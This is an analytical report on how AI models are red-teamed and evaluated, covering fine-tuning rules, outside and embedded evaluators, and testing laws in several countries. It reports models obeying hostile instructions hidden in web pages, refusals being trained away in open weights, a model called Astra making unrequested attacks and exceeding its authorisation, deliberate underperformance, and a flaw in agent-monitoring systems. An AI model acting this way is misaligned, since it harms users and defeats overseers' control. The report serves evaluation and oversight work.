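Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers focus too much on flaws in models and neglect how people, tools and organisations interact. They would begin red teaming before anyone writes code, by asking whether the job needs AI at all, and continue it through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. For a bank's chatbot, this would include checking whether staff rely on it too much and whether its answers get worse as the bank's products change. Some of these problems appear only after months of use, so no test before release could find them.

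Their argument rests on experience in computer security and on systems theory, not on measurements of what current red teams miss. They acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. They propose connecting the two levels of testing through a coordination centre. Firms would report flaws to the centre, which would pass them to everyone subscribed to news about that model. If a bank and a recruitment agency each reported a few odd replies, the developer could see that both problems came from the same source.

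### What only model tests find

Some faults belong to the model and can appear in any product that uses it. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images and text, and found it much easier to obtain illegal content through images than through text. A firm that uses the model only for text would never discover this. Another firm might add image uploads to its product years later and introduce the weakness without changing the model.

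Outsiders can see other shared faults, but the developer can measure them more easily. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts that did not mention gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss. They generated 50 images for each prompt and recorded the genders by hand. A firm that needs only four pictures for a brochure might not notice a gender bias.

A product test also misses abilities that the product does not use or that its filter hides. Microsoft's testers connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could conduct a scam by voice. A criminal might try this, but the maker of a customer service chatbot would have no reason to test for it.

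Model tests matter most when a developer publishes the weights. People who download them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot close their accounts if they misuse it. Firms can build new filters around a downloaded model, but nobody can force a criminal to do so. The downloaded model keeps its abilities, flaws and trained refusals, but not the developer's filters, so a test with those filters on does not show how safe the published model will be.

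### When someone changes the model

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, orders the ways customers can adapt a model by how deeply they change it. The shallowest are writing a different prompt, adjusting the temperature and connecting the model to a collection of documents, which leave the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters them. The deepest is distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

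Fine-tuning makes earlier test results less reliable, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. It can also add new faults, like those AuditBench planted deliberately, and it can tie a model's abilities to one harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they ran in another, while the original models varied far less.

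European law makes few of the people who modify models responsible for testing them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats exceeding this threshold as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

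A modifier that passes the threshold must document only its own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by that developer counts as part of the same model's life, so it never creates a new model with separate duties.

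The threshold measures the computation used to change a model, which can be a poor guide to the effect of the change. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word fragments. Further training uses roughly as much computation per fragment, so a modifier would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion. Someone who used 10 million fragments to train the model to stop refusing requests would use one 500,000th of that amount, and so would not become a provider, even if the change removed every refusal the developer had tested.

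Hacker and Holweg would keep a threshold based on computation but also ask whether a modification creates or increases a risk. They want the original developer to test the base model under standard conditions, and the modifier to test the new version in its intended setting. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later put the same request to both versions to find out whether a fault lies in the base model or the modification. This would work well for a hospital that adapts a model and wants to avoid liability, but not for a criminal, who will neither test the modified model nor tell anyone about it.

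### One model in three systems

Suppose Kestrel, the company in the earlier calendar, supplies its model to the bank for its filtered chatbot and to the software company for its coding agent, which can now also use the internet. Kestrel also publishes the weights, and a stranger retrains the model to refuse less often. Kestrel's own tests had produced these four findings:

| Kestrel's finding | Bank's filtered chatbot | Coding agent with internet access | Retrained open weights |
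|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs | Mostly does not carry over, because the chatbot has no tools for an attack | The ability carries over, though the success rate may differ | Probably carries over, and retraining could increase it |
| Kestrel's filter blocked 99% of requests for help with hacking | Carries over only if the bank uses Kestrel's service with the same filter | Uncertain, because Kestrel tested single requests and the agent works in many steps | Does not carry over, because the filter stays on Kestrel's servers |
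| The model wrote more discouraging replies to people with foreign surnames | Carries over unless the bank corrects it | Present, but seldom matters when the agent writes code | Probably carries over, unless retraining changes it |
| The model obeyed 0.5% of hostile instructions hidden in web pages | Of little use, because the chatbot does not read web pages | A rough guide, which the software company must check with its own tools | Unknown, because retraining may have weakened the model's resistance |

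The simulated attack matters to the software company because its agent has much of what Kestrel's testers gave the model. It shows what the agent could do if someone directed it at a target. A separate test is needed to find out whether the agent would attack without being asked, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulations but not in OpenAI's own test.

The filter's 99% is the result least likely to hold for the coding agent. An attacker could use the agent to carry out a series of steps that each look innocent, the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The software company would have to test whether the filter recognises a whole attack as well as a single request.

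A coding agent may read many pages, so even a 0.5% risk from each hostile page can add up. If the agent came across 100 pages with hostile instructions, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 39%. The damage would also depend on the agent's permissions. A programmer has the chance to stop a bad change if the agent can only suggest changes to the code, but not if it can publish code directly.

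The bank can't learn from any of the four findings whether its chatbot might show one customer another's balance, so it has to test that itself. The bank and the software company can repeat Kestrel's tests on their finished systems, and both have a business reason to do so.

Nobody is likely to test the retrained copy before the stranger uses it, so Kestrel has to retrain a copy of its own to refuse less often and run its tests again on it before publishing the weights. If the results are unacceptable, Kestrel can still keep the weights private and sell access to the model through its own servers.

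## Internal and outside testers

Kestrel can test a retrained copy of its model before publishing the weights because it has the weights. An outside tester would have to get them from Kestrel or persuade Kestrel to do the retraining. Unequal access explains much of the difference between internal and outside testing. A developer's own staff can start testing during training, compare successive versions to find out when a fault appeared, search the training data for its cause and repeat the test after a fix. Outsiders can do these things only as far as the developer lets them.

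Outside testers may have expertise that a software company lacks, for example in pathogens, and a bad result doesn't delay a product of their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Google and OpenAI, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise, though only "in appropriate contexts". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write that in AI audits generally, outsiders may lack critical data, while insiders may have a conflict of interest.

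### When a company's own tests stop a release

Internal testing can lead to a decision that costs the company money. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's staff could test the model as soon as it existed, and its managers could stop the release without waiting for a regulator. An outside tester who arrived two weeks before the launch might have found the same fault, but would have had less time to look for it and no power to delay the release.

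One shelved release does not show how a company usually decides. Outsiders don't know what result would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

The public learns about internal tests mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal, leaving an average of just over two outside evaluations per card. System cards can also give little detail on how testers reached a result, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

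The developer also chooses what goes into the card. If Kestrel ran eight tests on its filter and published only the six it passed, a reader could not tell that two were missing. Under the Code of Practice, Kestrel would have to give the AI Office all eight results if they were relevant to a systemic risk, but the Office would depend on Kestrel to report them.

### What each level of access allows

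Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, in which auditors can only send inputs and read the answers, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They thought white-box access would let auditors attack the model more effectively, fine-tune it and examine how it works. They also wanted auditors to be told how the developer had trained, tested and deployed the model. Auditors should state what access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence when access was more limited.

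| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, safeguards on | Attack the model as a customer could | That a failure they found is real, and how hard it was to find | Whether refusals and filters hide a dangerous ability |
| Answers only, safeguards removed | Measure what the model does when nothing blocks it | That the model has at least the ability it showed | Whether it underperformed, or could do more after further training |
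| White-box | Fine-tune the model, and record or change its internal activity | How much more ability further training brings out, and sometimes why the model behaved as it did | Whether the company's other safeguards work |
| Internal documents, staff and systems | Compare the company's claims with its records, and test its monitoring in operation | Whether the company does what it says | Whether there are faults that neither the records nor the tests reveal |

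Testers need more access to rule out a fault than to find one. Anyone with the ordinary product can look for a jailbreak, and one success proves that the model is vulnerable. But to argue that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, testers have to show that it did not fail their tests merely because it refused, ran in a weak harness or deliberately underperformed.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI offered outside testers versions of GPT-5 with the filters off and one that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers could use early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Even the most extensive access on the Institute's list did not include the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access and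 little information or time, and that the Code's call for "appropriate" access does not specify what access they should get.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that more access does not automatically produce better results, and the AuditBench experiments support this for white-box tools. But testers also want the weights for other purposes, such as fine-tuning a model to check whether it has been underperforming.

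Access also creates a security risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that an attacker who broke into an evaluator's network might use the evaluator's access to copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden faults. The danger is greatest with remote connections that expose a model's internals. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that matches types of access to their risks. A developer and an evaluator could use it to choose the least risky access that would still let them answer their question.

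### Faults that outsiders found

OpenAI reported that, within one business day, it fixed the two vulnerabilities that the US centre, CAISI, had found in ChatGPT Agent. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. OpenAI had an interest in presenting this work as a success, but it was also admitting that its own staff had missed the faults.

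An evaluator can also find faults in a company's internal systems. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, including one that could have greatly reduced the chance that Anthropic would monitor an agent's activity. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send questions to the model could not have found it.

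Outside testers may also get different results because they design different tests. AISI's simulations exposed Astra's unrequested attacks, but OpenAI's test with a decoy did not.

The two government institutes have tested many more models than these examples suggest. AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Its voluntary agreements with developers also allowed it to test in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government could take part.

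CAISI said its agreements supported voluntary product improvements, but its announcement listed no faults or fixes. The total of 40 therefore shows that developers were willing to provide access, but gives little indication of how much the tests improved their models.

### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Casper and three co-authors, is the largest attempt to find out whether companies respond to outside tests. The Center is a research institute at Harvard. Its researchers worked through 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026:

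1. They identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.
2. They kept 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks.
3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had fixed in advance, which 179 findings met.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access. The company had to say explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

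They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include faults that companies repaired, since a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, 57% of findings would have a fix, but the public record would look the same. The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators reported only to the company. These may include some of the most successful cases, since an evaluator who finds a serious weakness before release has good reason to tell the company privately.

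The study could also overstate evaluators' influence, because a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. The study counts responses and does not compare them with what the companies would have done without outside tests.

The findings still count against relying on publicity to make companies act. A bank that uses a model has no way to know whether the company fixed a fault, and neither does another evaluator who wants to check the repair. Casper et al. compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs.

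### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a campaigner at the group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies at all.

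Developers choose which outside testers get access to a model and for how long. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine Astra in five business days before the model's release. It reduced the scope of its tests to fit, then got only four days. NPR reports that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access, and the developer can invite a less demanding one.

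Publication often depends on the developer's terms as well. OpenAI let evaluators of GPT-5 publish without its approval once the model was out, provided they independently tested the released version. This freedom is useful, but other people can test that version too. The public needs outsiders' reports more when they cover what only those evaluators could see, such as an unreleased model without its safeguards.

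Public funding makes a tester independent of the developer but can make it dependent on the government of the day. About a month after CAISI announced its 40 evaluations, Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. The White House attributed the move to coordination problems.

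By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes critics who fear that the government could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

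None of this shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing. A developer can still say that the government has tested its model, and its customers will not know what the government found. AISI, by contrast, published its unfavourable results on Astra and an account of its own accident with live internet access.

### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could examine how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, which matters because the attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations began during internal tests.

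Evaluators had already tried the arrangement twice. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, and later METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. At OpenAI, they could ask staff how the company had compiled the data they were analysing, and they requested a more complete set of records when the first was too limited. But they could not question the model involved or inspect data from the infrastructure directly. Because the material was so extensive, they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

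Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It will pay for Accenture's work at first, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money.

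On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". AFP reports that they wanted to exclude evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that are paid depending on their findings, or that have other significant business with the companies. The last condition would probably exclude Accenture, which also works with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other firms.

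OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it names four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish what it finds, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
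- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on one of OpenAI's largest training runs.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI says that the assessors can see unreleased versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. This is much more access than most outside testers get, but less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

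OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil the pledge.

The restriction on conversations could matter more than the limits on documents. An employee who thinks a test was badly run may not want to say so if the company will hear of it first. The short duration is another weakness. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, while Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They would let the company remove sensitive information from the report, but the evaluator would keep editorial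 control and say whether the omissions affected the conclusions.

### Shortages, standards and secrets

Google warned in 2023 that qualified testers were in short supply, and they still are. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that there were only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in system safety, pointed out that people with the necessary skills have usually had some contact with the companies during their careers. Strict rules on independence would therefore make the shortage worse, as would embedded evaluation if organisations had to take staff away from testing models before release. Anthropic and Accenture's funding may pay to train more people, but they will not be ready in time to test models that are about to be released.

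There has been more progress on standards. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions that requires answers to questions about access, time and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. It cannot make a developer allow that much time, but because of it, the public knows that SecureBio had four business days. OpenAI had published its own advice on valid outside tests, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), about three months earlier.

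Kim and colleagues say the processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are only beginning to develop. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a public or other oversight body should designate and supervise organisations that test AI. If the testers found a fault, the company would document its corrections, and the testers would check that the fault was gone and that the repair had not caused related faults. This would provide the evidence of repairs that the Belfer Center's researchers usually could not find.

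The proposal also addresses Google's concern about trade secrets by dividing the results. The company under assessment and the oversight body would receive the full report. If the evaluation combined information from Kestrel and the bank, each would get the findings relevant to its own system but not the other's confidential information. The bank could learn how often the model misinforms its customers without seeing how Kestrel trained it.

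Evaluators also have secrets, because a developer that sees their test questions can train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting the privacy of both sides. OpenAI offered to keep no record of GPT-5 testers' data where technically feasible.

Google feared that an expert who tested several competitors would carry secrets from one to another. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised, and inspectors from the European Central Bank work in secure offices inside the banks. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods, supervised visits and company-owned computers for AI evaluators. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less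 of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

Payment could attract more testers. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, proposed a market for this in April 2024. They work at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, and divide the job into four roles:

- The developer supplies the model and pays for the tests.
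- An independent organiser recruits the other participants and gives them secure access to the model.
- Red teamers try to make the model misbehave. They earn more for a harmful result than for a trivial one, and more for a new kind of attack or failure than for a familiar one.
- Validators decide whether the behaviour was really unwanted and how serious it was, so that red teamers do not judge their own success.

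If the average reward were 5,000 euros, a developer would pay 200,000 euros if red teamers found 40 faults in its model, and 50,000 if they found 10. Developers would therefore save money by testing thoroughly themselves first. Rewarding novelty would also discourage red teamers from all reporting the same jailbreak.

Rehse and colleagues propose measuring how much money or skill it takes to make a model misbehave in a particular context. Knowing that a red team spent 50,000 euros trying to obtain malware and failed, for example, is more informative than knowing only that it failed. Each measurement would apply to only one context, so a regulator would still have to choose which contexts to test.

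The proposal compares this with financial auditing, where companies pay outside firms to check their accounts. It has the same weakness as auditing, because the developer commissions the organiser, and an organiser that wants to be hired again has a reason to recruit gentle red teamers or cautious validators. If a regulator assigned the organiser and set the rewards, developers could still pay for the tests without choosing who runs them.

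## Whether the law should compel testing

In Rehse and colleagues' market for red teaming, a developer that expected outsiders to find many faults could decline to take part unless the law required it. A law can require a developer to run a test, report the results, pass the test, or let government staff test the model.

The effect of a testing law depends on what it requires. Suppose a company's model turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking. If the law only requires a test, the company can read the result and release the model anyway. If the law only requires the company to report any tests it runs, the company can avoid reporting the problem by not testing for hacking. A required pass mark could stop the release, but only if the test covers hacking. Government testers might find something the company missed, if they have enough staff and time.

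| Regime | What it compels | Scope | Tester | Timing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Running tests | Models with systemic risk | Developer, plus outsiders under the Code | Before release, under the Code | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
| US order of 2023 | Reporting red-team results | The most powerful models | Developer | During development | None since its revocation in January 2025 |
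| US testing agreements | Nothing | Five developers | CAISI | Before and after release | None |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing | Models above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing | Companies that signed | Internal and external auditors | Left to the companies | None |
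| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Outside verification and incident reports | Verification only for the very largest developers | Licensed private verifiers | Continuous | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Publishing safety frameworks and risk assessments; Illinois adds outside audits | The largest developers | Developer, plus an auditor in Illinois | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
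| China | Passing tests | Generative AI services for the public | Provider, or a body it hires | Before launch | The service cannot lawfully launch |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Developers that agree | AISI | Before and after release | None |

### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Since then, federal testing has depended on developers' consent.

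CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that models with security implications should be released "after they've been proven safe". But Trump called off the first planned signing of an executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft asked companies to submit models voluntarily 90 days before release, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

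The order he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days. As set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing does so.
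3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. It covers only a model's hacking ability, not whether anyone can explain the model's behaviour or predict how often it will misbehave.

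The White House completed the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say that a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Altman said so.

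In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

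The administration can also restrict a model without a testing law. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. Developers have a reason to avoid voluntary testing if it could lead to a ban.

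Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord in September that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Congress has no consensus on what a binding law should contain.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

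The duties increase with the developer's size. A "very large" developer would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The proposal also provides for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The verifier would judge the company's whole approach to risk, so it might rely partly on the company's own test results.

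An unfavourable assessment would not automatically stop a release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, but only on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A serious but less urgent fault would not meet that condition.

Senators discussed a more direct form of state testing. Their September draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would have overridden some state laws. The negotiators were also considering how the government might block an unsafe model, with the company able to challenge the decision in federal court.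 Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Interest in testing remained bipartisan. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In November, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

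The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since. Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas the original sought a uniform national standard. Any bill that has not passed by early January, when the current Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

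Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). Developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess their models for catastrophic risks, but the law prescribes no particular test, pass mark or outside tester.

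New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that late amendments brought the act close to California's law. Both are essentially disclosure laws.

Legislators in New York and California tried to require outside testing. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included this requirement, but fierce opposition led legislators to remove it. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside testers.

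Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls these audits the main feature that sets the Illinois law apart, while CSIS classes them as third-party evaluation. An audit can be very different from an evaluation, because an auditor might check that a company followed its own testing plan but never test the model directly.

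SB 53's penalties are also lighter than those in California's first attempt, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill required annual outside audits and tied fines to the cost of training a model, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a first fine could have reached $10 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, one with $500 million.

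SB 53 could still make some tests compulsory. If Kestrel's published framework says it will run a simulated attack on a company network before every release, Kestrel has to run one. But this gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, for example by promising only "appropriate testing".

### China and the United Kingdom

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model for internal use without the assessment or filing.

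Under a technical standard published in February 2024, the provider of a service, or a body it hires, assesses the service using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. These cover 31 risks, such as discrimination and content that the state considers politically harmful. The assessor puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the service, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

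Two further question banks have at least 500 questions each, one with questions the service should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The provider samples at least 300 questions from each. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

China's tests mostly measure the output a service gives its users. A high score would not show whether the underlying model could break into a company's network if someone removed its safeguards. China imposes the strictest consequence for failing, but its tests leave out much of what the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to examine.

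The United Kingdom relies on developers agreeing to testing. No British law requires them to give AISI their models, yet AISI has published some of the most detailed test results on the newest ones.

Many countries would find a testing law hard to enforce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. It recommends dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

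### Whether developers keep voluntary promises

One objection to compulsory testing is that the leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them too. CAISI's 40 evaluations and AISI's published results support this. A company can also start testing at once, while a law takes years to pass.

Testing varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Project Midas, which tracks the promises AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse.

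These grades need some caution because the Institute campaigns for compulsory testing. Its finding also concerns what companies report, so a company that tested in secret would look the same as one that did not test. The Seoul promises, too, cover more than testing. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that voluntary testing already achieves what a law would. If four of seven companies do not report such tests, customers and governments cannot rely on those companies to have done them.

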